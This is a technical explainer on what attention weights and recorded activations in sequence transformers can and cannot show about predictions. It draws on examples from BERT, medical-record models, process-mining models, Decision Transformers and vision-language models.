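# Inspecting attention and activations in sequence transformers: what it can and cannot explain

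## How a sequence transformer computes a prediction, and what can be recorded

A sequence transformer is a neural network that takes an ordered list of items, called tokens, and predicts either a label for the whole list or the next token. Chatbots use this design on text, where a token may be a fragment of a word. Medical researchers and process analysts have adopted it because their data also come as ordered lists, such as the diagnoses in a patient's record or the steps in a bank's processing of a loan application.

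A transformer does not give reasons for its predictions. A common way to look for them is to record the numbers the network computes between input and output, especially its attention weights. An attention weight is a share between 0 and 1 that sets how much one position in the sequence draws on another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that attention might make models more interpretable and discussed example patterns in an appendix. How far such interpretations can be trusted depends on what the recorded numbers are and where in the computation they occur.

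### Turning text, patients and loans into tokens

A tokenizer splits text into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a language model whose architecture many medical models copy, has a vocabulary of 30,000 of these pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

A patient's history must be converted into the same format. *BEHRT* (2019), an early model of this kind, treated each diagnosis as a word, each visit as a sentence and the whole medical history as a document. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which takes a list of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), each with the patient's age at first diagnosis. The model also receives sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol consumption as tokens. The team added "no event" tokens at random to each history,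 about one every five years, to break up long empty stretches. The model outputs a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death.

For loans, the raw data is an event log, a table in which each row records one step. *Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction* (2021) shows part of a real log. In case 173694, employee 10609 assessed an application for a loan of 7,000 at 1:05 a.m. on 5 November 2011.

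A row of event data can be encoded as one token or several, and this choice determines what an attention weight can refer to. In *Transformers for cardiac patient mortality risk prediction from heterogeneous electronic health records*, Antikainen, Linnosmaa and colleagues (2023) wrote each event as a string containing the event type, the patient's age and county of residence, and then details specific to that type, such as a laboratory value or drug code. Each event therefore took up many tokens. Their models accepted 512 tokens, which held at most 38 of one patient's 111 recorded events, so nothing inside the network could reflect the rest. In *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer*, Spaeh, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one token per event to predict the next step in a business process. A separate attention step first combines the event's context fields, such as credit score and employee,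 into that token. An attention weight in the main network therefore refers to a whole process step and not to an individual field such as credit score.

To average over many tokens, analysts sort them into token types that they choose themselves, such as diagnosis, medication, age or punctuation. For example, an analyst could group the tokens in Antikainen and colleagues' data on Finnish heart patients by the 14 kinds of event or by attribute (age, code, unit), and would get different averages from the same recording.

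### Inside a layer

The network begins by giving each token a learned vector. In BERT, this vector is the sum of three vectors, for the token, its position in the list and the segment of text it belongs to. BEHRT adds a fourth for the patient's age, and *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) adds up to three more for the broader disease groups above each code. Because these vectors are summed before the first layer, an attention weight on a position that combines "type 2 diabetes" and "age 58" cannot separate the diagnosis from the age.

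The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A position's hidden state is the vector that represents it after a given layer. This vector has 768 entries in BERT-base (the smaller of the two original BERT models), 120 in Delphi-2M and 64 in the process model of Spaeh and colleagues.

In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then works on every position separately. In the original design, the feed-forward network multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives the outputs of the feed-forward neurons. It then multiplies these by a second matrix to get back to the old width. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a layer typically has more feed-forward neurons than the hidden state has entries; BERT-base has 3,072 per layer.

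A residual connection adds the input of each attention or feed-forward step to its output, so information can pass through a layer unchanged. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Their account leaves out the rescaling of vectors that real models perform between steps. Because of the residual connections, a position's own content can reach the output by a path that the attention weights don't show.

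Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel (12 in BERT-base), each with its own learned matrices. A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The head sets the attention weights by comparing the receiving position's query with the keys of all positions it may draw on. The value is the content that a position passes on.

The positions a head can draw on depend on the model's design. In BERT, every position can draw on all others, earlier and later. Models that predict the next token, such as Delphi-2M and the process model, mask everything later in the list, and Delphi-2M also masks tokens recorded at the same age.

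The model computes its output from the final hidden state at one position, so that position matters more than the rest. In a BERT classifier, this prediction position is a special token at the start of the sequence. In a next-event model, it is the latest event. An explanation of a prediction has to start from that position's attention row, even if other rows show striking patterns.

### One row of attention, worked by hand

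Vaswani and colleagues write the computation of one head as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes every row of weights positive and gives it a sum of 1.

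An invented patient has four tokens: hypertension at age 51, type 2 diabetes at 58, a "no event" token at 60 and chest pain at 63. Chest pain is the prediction position. In this example, keys have length 4 and values have length 2 (both have length 64 in BERT-base), and the query at chest pain is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
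|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.087 | (6, 0) | (0.523, 0) |
| Type 2 diabetes | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.644 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.322, 0.322) |
| No event | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.032 | (1, −1) | (0.032, −0.032) |
| Chest pain | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.237 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.474) |

The fifth column adds up to 31.193, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights. The last column adds up to (0.877, 0.764), the head's result for this position. The head multiplies this result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream, as the other heads do with their results.

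The division by √d keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores tend to be larger in magnitude when d is large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. Without the division, "diabetes" in the example would get a weight of 0.865 instead of 0.644.

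Hypertension contributes more to the first output number than diabetes does because its value vector is larger, even though an attention map of this row would show diabetes with by far the largest of the four weights. Conversely, some tokens in trained models receive large weights but contribute little. These tokens, called attention sinks, are often the first token or a separator.

### What one forward pass leaves behind

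A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. A researcher can save each intermediate result the network computes during that run. For BERT-base and an input of 512 tokens, at four bytes per number, the storage required is as follows.

| Recording | How many numbers | Total | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 12 layers × 12 heads × 512 × 512 | 37.7 million | 151 MB |
| Neuron outputs | 12 layers × 512 × 3,072 | 18.9 million | 75 MB |
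| Hidden states, with the starting vectors | 13 × 512 × 768 | 5.1 million | 20 MB |

Queries, keys, values and the scores before the softmax can also be recorded. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the sequence length, while the counts in the other two rows grow linearly. In BERT-base, attention weights outnumber neuron outputs once an input exceeds 256 tokens.

A set of 144 matrices of 512 by 512 weights is too large to read in full, so any figure in a paper shows a selection or an average, and any claim based on it depends partly on the choice of layer and head. This is less of a problem with small models. The process model of Spaeh and colleagues has four layers of four heads, and on a loan case with 15 events its main network produces 16 triangular matrices of 120 weights each, 1,920 in all.

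### Who can make the recording

Recording attention and hidden states requires the model's weights (its learned parameters) and control over the code that runs them. When a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can vary the input and compare the returned text, and sometimes probabilities, but they can't record attention or hidden states. Medical models are also harder to inspect because realistic inputs are patient records. Antikainen and colleagues share even their anonymised data only on request and with a steering committee's approval.

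Having a model's weights does not always make its attention matrices available to record. Storing a full matrix takes a lot of memory, so fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention work through it in blocks, keep running totals and discard the blocks. The head's output is the same, but there is no full matrix left to read. To see the attention weights, a researcher can switch to a slower standard implementation, or save the queries and keys and recompute the softmax for the rows of interest.

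Other designs modify or replace softmax attention. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys sparse variants, which compute weights only for some pairs of positions, and linear variants, which approximate the softmax to avoid computation that grows quadratically with sequence length. State-space layers such as Mamba instead carry a fixed-size state along the sequence. If a model combines these layers with softmax attention, its attention maps cover only part of the information that moves between positions, though its hidden states can still be recorded.

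### Where attention went, what mattered, what was computed

People who inspect a transformer tend to slide between three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is about routing, for example that in a given head and layer, the prediction position gave 64% of its attention weight to position 2. A recorded weight is enough to establish this. Writers often shorten the claim to "where the model looked", but it refers only to a position, and after the first layer the hidden state at that position may hold content from many tokens.

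An input influences a prediction if changing the input would change the prediction, so supporting a claim of influence requires changing the input. Spaeh and colleagues did this for a loan case with four events. The step that blends context fields gave 95% of its weight to the credit score, and the model predicted acceptance with a probability that rounds to 1.00. When the team replaced only the credit score with one from another case, the probability of acceptance fell to zero and the model predicted a refusal. They repeated the test at 48 high-confidence positions in each of several logs. On two loan logs, the field with the most attention was also the one whose replacement affected the prediction most in 94% and 83% of positions, compared with 20% and 8.3% by chance. This is good agreement for a single attention step over a handful of labelled fields, but in roughly one in six positions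 on the second log, the most-attended field was not the most influential.

The same model shows that a low weight doesn't prove a field is irrelevant. The name of the current activity carries more information about the next activity than any other field does, yet the blending step gave it less attention than it would get by chance. Spaeh and colleagues explain that the main network already receives the activity by another route.

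In Delphi-2M, attention and influence on predictions agree, at least in broad trends. Its attention maps show that cancer diagnoses receive attention for long periods and septicaemia only briefly. Shmatko and colleagues also computed SHAP values, which estimate each token's effect on a prediction by running the model many times on partial histories. These values also show that cancers have a lasting effect on predicted mortality and septicaemia a short one.

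The hardest claim to establish is how the network computed its prediction, including which information it moved, what it combined that information with, and by what rule. Neither recording attention weights nor swapping inputs is enough to establish this. The credit-score test shows that the score decided the case, but not whether the model applies a threshold or weighs the score against the loan amount. Elhage and colleagues explain why attention weights are insufficient. One set of matrices determines which position a head draws on, and a separate set determines what it carries over from that position, so two heads with identical attention maps can move entirely different information.

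### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a forecast of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

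Delphi-2M, by contrast, predicts septicaemia, which is mostly diagnosed in hospital, at eight times the rate for people whose history contains any other hospital data. Shmatko and colleagues trace much of this pattern to gaps in how the records were assembled. A faithful explanation of a high predicted risk might therefore have to cite the source of the records, which doctors would not find convincing. An explanation citing earlier infections would sound more plausible but could misdescribe how the model made its prediction.

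Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They argue that showing that users decide better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models with built-in attention to the same standard as any other, since the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs proof.

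They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find such an input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

On their account, an attention heat map represents some parts of the input as more relevant than others. This assumes that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they report without endorsing. It fails for two drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together, because a map with one number per token cannot represent the combined effect of the pair.

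## Averages over many inputs: attention by token type and layer

Researchers who record attention over many inputs usually group the tokens by type and plot the average attention each type receives at each layer. The shape of the resulting curves depends partly on how many tokens of each type there are, where those tokens appear in the sequence, and what the researchers averaged over.

### From weights to curves

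The procedure has five steps.

1. Assign each token to one type. Where several tokens make up one word or event, combine them first. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, added up the attention going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the attention coming from them, so that each word's outgoing attention still totals 1.
2. Choose the attending position. To study predictions, take the prediction position. Many studies average over all positions instead, which describes the model's general traffic.
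3. In each head, add up the weights that fall on each type.
4. Average these sums over the heads of a layer, then over the inputs.
5. Plot the averages against layer depth.

For $N$ inputs and $H$ heads per layer, the share of type $T$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$S_T^{\ell}=\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{x}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j:\,\text{type}(j)=T}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{p,j}(x)$$

where $p$ is the prediction position of input $x$ and $\alpha^{\ell,h}_{p,j}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$. In every layer, the shares of all types add up to 1. An analyst can put attribution scores, such as SHAP values, through the same sums.

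BERT makes its prediction about a whole input from the classification token at the start. An average of attention over all attending positions would mostly describe the other tokens, so it can hide how this one behaves. Clark and colleagues found that in most layers the classification token spreads its attention about as broadly as other tokens do, but in the last layer its attention has an entropy of 3.89 nats, which is as broad as an even spread over 49 tokens.

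Papers average attention weights in different ways. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) pools the weights from every position of every sentence and divides by the total, so longer sentences count for more. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) zeroes attention to the start token, then averages over heads and then over layers, which removes any difference between early and late layers.

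### Shares, counts and ratios

A token type that appears many times receives a lot of attention even from a head that spreads its weight evenly. Suppose a patient's history has 20 tokens, and the prediction position distributes its attention as follows.

| Token type | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of attention | Attention per token | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 12 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
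| Medication | 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Age | 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Special | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

By raw share, diagnoses lead and the special token comes last. Dividing by the share of tokens reverses the order: a diagnosis gets less than the average token, and the special token gets twice as much. Over many inputs, the ratio is

$$R_T^{\ell}=\frac{S_T^{\ell}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_x n_T(x)/n(x)}$$

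where $n(x)$ counts the positions that the prediction position can draw on and $n_T(x)$ counts those of type $T$. A value of 1 is what an even spread would give.

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The raw share measures how much of the head's weighted sum comes from diagnoses in total, and the ratio shows whether the head gives more weight to a diagnosis than to other tokens. Raw shares alone therefore don't support a paper's conclusion that the model "focuses on diagnoses", which depends on the ratio.

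Special tokens also complicate the comparison. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is useful to a head, the weight has to go somewhere, often to a special token. Many analysts therefore drop that token and rescale the rest. In the example, the ratios then become 0.84 for diagnoses and 1.27 for medications and ages. If the special token had taken 0.90 of the attention, readers would need to know that the rescaled figures describe only the remaining tenth.

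### Early tokens and nearby tokens

In models that predict the next token, the mask on later positions gives early tokens an advantage that has nothing to do with their content. Position 1 is available to every position, and position 20 only to itself and whatever follows. Take a sequence of 20 tokens and a head that always spreads its attention evenly over what it can reach. Averaged over all attending positions, the first token receives

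$$\frac{1}{20}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{20}\right)\approx 0.18$$

of the attention, and the last token receives 0.0025. If sex and birth year always open a patient's record, a plot averaged over all positions will show them high in every layer of an indifferent model.

The effect can change how striking a finding looks. Vig and Belinkov studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and found that 57% of its attention went to the first token of the sentence. Under the mask, an even spread would give that token about 14%, so it received about 4 times the baseline. Comparing 57% with 1/28, because the sentences averaged about 28 tokens, would ignore the mask and raise the ratio to 16. Analysts can compute the correct baseline by replacing each row with an even spread over the positions it can reach, or avoid the problem by using only the prediction position.

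That correction works within one layer, but the advantage of early positions builds up across layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows this mathematically and in experiments. Positions in deeper layers draw on hidden states that already mix in earlier tokens, so the influence of the first positions grows with depth. For example, if the even-spread head is used in two stacked layers without residual connections, the first token supplies 18% of what reaches the last position, although its weight in that position's row is 5% in both layers.

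Residual connections weaken this drift, and position encodings can work against it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) models all three together and derives broad, often U-shaped profiles, in which the start and end of the input have more influence than the middle. The paper estimates each token's influence by multiplying attention matrices through the layers while accounting for the residual path, which a plot of raw attention by layer leaves out. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between estimated and measured influence was about 85% lower than when the same calculation omitted the residual path or used a fixed one.

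Nearby tokens can have an advantage as well. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses only GPT-2's weights to split its first-layer attention scores into terms that depend on the tokens, their positions, or both. The purely positional terms give nearby positions higher scores. In a patient's history, a token type that tends to occur late, such as hospital procedures, could therefore score high in an early layer simply because it is recent.

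The same content can also receive different attention weights at different positions. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) describes a test in which a model had to retrieve one value from a list of 50 key-value pairs. In the layers involved in retrieval, the relevant pair received more attention at the start or end of the prompt than in the middle. When the order of the input doesn't matter, an analyst can shuffle the tokens and average over the different orders. Order does matter in medical histories and process logs, so the best available control is to compare token types at equal distances from the prediction position.

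### Separators in BERT and nouns in GPT-2

Clark and colleagues gave BERT-base 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. A separator token followed each paragraph. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together received over half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. The token type that received the most attention also changed with depth. Heads in early layers attended most to the classification token, those in middle layers to the separators, and those in deep layers to periods and commas.

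Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to a separator when the head's usual function does not apply. One head in layer 8, for example, links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head most words that are not nouns attend to a separator. The attention coming from the separators is evidence against another explanation, that they gather a summary of each segment for other positions to collect. Separators that did this should attend to the whole segment, but more than 90% of their attention went to themselves and each other.

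To test the proposal, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's output. From layer 5 on, attention to the separators is high, but the gradients for it are very small. Slightly more or less attention to the token type that received the most would therefore have made almost no difference. Gradients only describe small changes, so this test doesn't show what would happen if the separators were removed entirely. Still, it was early and direct evidence against treating high average attention as a measure of importance.

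Vig and Belinkov sorted the tokens in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences by part of speech. They left out attention to the first token, which they regarded as a default target for heads that had detected nothing relevant. This excluded more than 97% of the attention in some heads. The parts of speech that received the remaining attention varied with layer depth. The five heads that attended most strongly to determiners such as "the" were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most strongly to proper nouns were all in the last three. This fits other evidence that deeper layers handle more abstract properties of text, though a correlation with depth does not establish what the heads do with the nouns.

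Their results also show how the filtering step can produce a pattern. In the first layers, the share of attention coming *from* each part of speech was roughly the same in every head. Heads in those layers send little attention to the first token, so each word keeps nearly its full weight of 1 after filtering, and the share is close to that part of speech's frequency in the text.

### What the mean over heads hides

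In GPT-2, nouns received 21% of attention on average over all heads but 43% in one head of layer 9. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, Vig and Belinkov found a head that gave it more than twice its average share. Averaging over a layer hides such heads. If one head in twelve gives medications 0.90 of its attention and the other eleven give them 0.05 each, the layer's average is 0.12. If medications make up a fifth of the tokens, the plot would show the layer giving them less attention than their share of the tokens.

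BERT's heads are at least as specialised. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a simple parser that predicts the most-attended word. One head found the right verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best rule based on fixed distance. Another matched determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. No single head did well on grammar overall. The best scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. In vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that only a few heads matter significantly for spatial reasoning, fewer than for other functions, so a layer average would mix those few with all the rest.

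Even a single head's average can mislead. The GPT-2 head whose attention best matched grammatical relations was in layer 4, with 42% of its weight on grammatically related pairs. But this head attends to the previous token, which in the corpus used has a 42% chance of being grammatically related to the current one. Vig and Belinkov detected this with a second statistic, which measures how much a head's weights vary between inputs at the same positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, this head scored 0.004, so its pattern could hardly depend on the words.

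*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows many inputs without averaging them, so clusters and outliers stay visible. It plots one head's queries and keys from many sentences in a single scatterplot, arranged so that pairs with high attention tend to lie close together. The plot does not include value vectors, so it does not show what the head passes on.

### Punctuation early, content words later

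More recent work combines the averages with interventions. In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analysed LLaMA 2-7B, an open language model with 32 layers, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. They measured attention from the first token of the answer to the question's tokens, which they sorted into punctuation, conceptual words and functional words. Punctuation receives the most attention in layers 0 to 4. Attention to conceptual words rises from layer 5 to 16, falls from 17 to 27 and rises again in the last four layers. Attention to functional words stays low throughout.

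Wu and colleagues plot raw shares of attention, so the number of tokens of each type matters. In their example question, "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", they class four words as conceptual (most, popular, sport, Japan) and four as functional (what, is, the, in), so comparing those two types is fair in this case. Punctuation has only two tokens, the question mark and the start token, so correcting for counts would increase its lead in the early layers.

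The start token is a bigger problem because Wu and colleagues count it as punctuation, and in their example it receives strong attention in nearly every layer. Vig and Belinkov excluded this token, and Clark and colleagues plotted special tokens separately from periods and commas. The early lead for "punctuation" may therefore come more from an attention sink than from question marks and commas.

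The team then suppressed attention to one token type at a time, in one stretch of layers, by setting the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights zero and increases the other weights so that the total is still one. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a text, accuracy fell most when they intervened in the earliest layers. Suppressing punctuation lowered accuracy the most, and suppressing functional words lowered it the least.

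These results rank the types in much the same order as attention does, but the test disrupts the model more when it removes highly attended tokens, because doing so scales up the remaining weights more. Removing a type that holds 70% of a row multiplies every other weight by 3.3, compared with 1.1 for a type that holds 10%. A large drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing the content of the suppressed tokens or from amplifying the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the damage from suppressing punctuation may come from disturbing the start token's anchoring role.

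They also used these findings to build a method for reducing factual errors. It runs the model with and without suppression and shifts the output away from that of the suppressed run. On one TruthfulQA score, suppressing conceptual words in layers 5 to 16 raised LLaMA 2-7B from 34.2 to 37.7, while suppressing punctuation in the same layers lowered it to 32.3. This fits the claim that conceptual words matter in the middle layers. But on another TruthfulQA score, suppressing punctuation in those layers gave a better result than suppressing conceptual words, at 64.2 against 62.9, so the improvement only partly supports the layer-by-layer account.

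### Return tokens and the redesigned Decision Transformers

Researchers on decision-making models have gone further and redesigned an architecture because of an attention average. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns to act from recorded episodes, such as those of a simulated robot walking. Each time step supplies three tokens: the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the reward still to be collected. A user sets a target return at the start, and the system subtracts each reward as it comes in, so the return-to-go ends at zero if the model meets the target exactly.

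In practice, the return-to-go often ends far from zero. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained the model on data from a simulated "ant" robot and gave it a range of target returns. For every target, the return-to-go fell almost linearly to well below zero, which suggests that the model took little account of it. They then averaged the first-layer attention from the current state token, where the model predicts its action. State tokens received most of this attention and return tokens very little. Each type makes up about a third of the sequence, so token counts do not explain the gap. They concluded that too little information about the return gets through the attention layers.

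Their redesign takes the return tokens out of the main sequence and uses them in two other places. A separate attention step draws only on return tokens. Another step computes a scale and a shift from the return at each time step and applies them to that step's state and action, without using attention weights. On a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, the average distance from the target on one of the ant datasets fell from 23.2 to 3.5.

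The overshooting is good evidence that the target had little influence, and this evidence does not depend on attention. There is less support for the other part of the diagnosis, that low attention weights were the cause. When Tanaka and colleagues removed the separate attention step and kept the scale and shift, the model retained between 64% and 96% of the reduction in error on four simulated robots, so most of the benefit was available without any attention to return tokens. The attention measurement also covered only one layer of a model trained on one dataset, and later layers could have used the returns more.

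*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. Consecutive values of the return-to-go differ by the reward received in between, so the sequence of returns carries the same information as the current return plus the past rewards. In the standard theory of decisions under partial information, past rewards add nothing about the current state beyond what observations and actions already provide. On this view, the model has too many return tokens, and they draw attention away from useful ones. The redesign removes them all from the transformer and uses only the current return, again as a scale and a shift, just before the model outputs an action.

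This version also beats the original Decision Transformer, by between 0.5 and 31.1 points on nine robot datasets. Wang and colleagues also masked the past return tokens in the original architecture, which removes the supposed distraction and changes little else. Scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. On the dataset where the redesign gained most, masking raised the score from 68.3 to 69.1, while the full redesign reached 99.4. Past returns may well be redundant, but their presence explains very little of the original model's lower scores.

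To explain the improvement, Wang and colleagues also compare attention maps averaged over 1,000 steps. The redesigned model concentrates its attention on recent time steps, while the original spreads it more widely. They think a focus on recent steps is right for tasks where the latest state is enough. The maps changed in this way for both robots they show, but scores rose by 4.3 to 31.1 points across datasets for one robot and by only 0.5 to 6.1 for the other.

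One team concluded that return tokens received too little attention, the other that there were too many return tokens, and both improved their scores. Both redesigns give the current return a direct route to the action, and the two ablations suggest that this route produced most of the improvement. The better scores show that the redesigns help, but not that too little attention was the problem. Testing that diagnosis would require raising the attention to return tokens in a trained Decision Transformer, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the robot starts to follow its target.

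### Image tokens in vision-language models

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and places them in the same sequence as the text. For example, the open model LLaVA turns a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 tokens. Researchers have repeatedly measured how much attention image tokens get.

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) averages the attention from LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer tokens over 1,000 image-text pairs, and reports both the total for each token type and the attention per token. Image tokens made up 64% of the input. In the 30 layers after the second, 85% of the attention went to the system prompt, a standard instruction at the start of the input, which received 472 times as much attention per token as the image. A few tokens within the system prompt received most of this attention, so the curve's label again hides something like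 an attention sink.

Chen and colleagues inferred that image tokens contribute little in the deeper layers and tested this by deleting some. After layer 2 of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, they could remove the half of the image tokens that received the least attention without lowering average performance. The deeper layers evidently do not need that half, but this may be because neighbouring patches of a picture often carry the same information, or because the first two layers have already copied what matters into other tokens, as Chen and colleagues propose. Neither explanation implies that the remaining image tokens have little effect.

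Later papers disagree on what a low or high share means. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) treats weak attention to the relevant part of an image as a fault to correct in training. Its intuition is that the word "cat" should attend strongly to the region showing the cat. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) averages the heads in each layer and takes a higher weight to mean that image tokens contributed more to the predicted word.

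*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested that second reading. It systematically removed image tokens to estimate how much each one contributed to the flow of information from image to text in LLaVA models, then compared these estimates with the attention weights. The tokens that mattered often had high weights, but so did many others. A layer's total for "image" therefore includes weight on tokens that did not matter.

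Interventions on a whole token type give stronger evidence about influence. *Chain of Spatial Thoughts* (2026) studies a model with extra tokens meant to carry spatial information. When the model could no longer attend to them while answering, its score for judging object size fell by 15.3 points. The model had come to rely on those tokens, although blocking them also raises every other attention weight, as in the LayerCake experiment. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids this side effect by replacing what a layer computes for image tokens, or for text tokens, with an average recorded on training examples. This removes the information specific to one picture, while the attention pattern can stay closer to normal.

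### From the average to one prediction

An average attention share of 0.24 for medications could mean that medications received about 0.24 in every patient, or that they received 0.96 in a quarter of patients and nothing in the rest. In the second case, no patient's share is close to the average. Plotting the spread between inputs alongside the mean would distinguish the two cases.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, attention tends to start spread over the whole image and narrow towards the relevant region in deeper layers. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) reports that this holds for simple scenes with a clear target, but that attention can stay scattered even in deep layers when the image has rich textures and colours. The paper links this scatter to wrong answers. A curve averaged over many images would show attention narrowing with depth, even though it stays scattered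 for many of the images on which the model fails.

A carefully normalised average can support a statement such as "in layer 10, across these 1,000 patients, medications received 1.2 times their share of the attention". This describes the model's overall behaviour on that sample, and it is useful for comparing layers or models and for choosing which heads to test. It does not explain the risk the model assigned to any one of those patients, whose own attention row may differ greatly from the mean.

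## Case studies: reading attention token by token in one prediction

To explain a single prediction, researchers look at individual attention rows instead of averages. They choose an input, a layer and one or more heads, plot the weights, and use the plot to suggest how the model reached its output. Papers that introduce a new transformer often include one or two such case studies as evidence that the model is interpretable.

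### Drawing the picture

In a heatmap, each row is an attending position, each column is a position it can attend to, and the colour of each cell shows the weight. A line diagram lists the tokens twice, side by side, and connects each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it attends to. BertViz, a tool by Jesse Vig, draws line diagrams in which every head has its own colour and a stronger colour means a larger weight. Another interactive tool, exBERT, also lets users mask a token or search a body of text for tokens with similar hidden states for comparison.

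A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention maps for each input. BertViz can also overlay any combination of heads in a layer, so there are 4,095 possible pictures per layer and 49,140 for the whole model. The analyst also chooses which patient to show and usually crops the picture to make it legible.

When an analyst can choose among 144 heads, some attention maps will look sensible by chance. Suppose a map covers 50 tokens, three of which give the patient's age, and each head's largest weight falls on a random token. Each head then has a 6% chance of putting its largest weight on an age token. If the 144 heads are independent, about nine will do so on average, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 7,400. Trained heads are neither random nor independent, so these figures don't describe a real model, but they show why one map that fits a story is weak evidence when the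 analyst had so many to choose from.

### An 83-year-old patient in two models

Antikainen and colleagues trained BERT and XLNet, a later design that had outperformed BERT on many language tasks, to predict whether a heart patient would die within six months. They then gave both models the record of an 83-year-old from the test set. The patient died within six months, as XLNet had predicted, while BERT had predicted survival. The patient's latest event was coded as operation H0519, a simulation film that may have been used to plan radiotherapy. In the preceding year the patient had also had an angiography, a stent and a procedure to widen a coronary artery.

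The team used BertViz to visualize the attention around each model's classification token. In the fifth of XLNet's six layers, this token attended most to the patient's age, which appears three times in the visualization, and to the operation code. Most of XLNet's other layers showed the same pattern. In BERT's last layer, the classification token attended to some laboratory results, and age was not the main focus in any of BERT's layers.

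The two pictures cover different parts of the patient's history, regardless of what the models learned, so they don't establish that XLNet used the patient's advanced age and possible start of cancer treatment while BERT used neither. Both models receive the events from oldest to latest, but XLNet's classification token is at the end of the sequence and BERT's is at the start. Each picture covers only the 50 tokens nearest to the classification token, or about four of the up to 38 events in the input. XLNet's picture therefore covers the patient's latest events, and BERT's covers the oldest ones that fitted in the input. The operation code could not have appeared in BERT's picture, however much attention it received.

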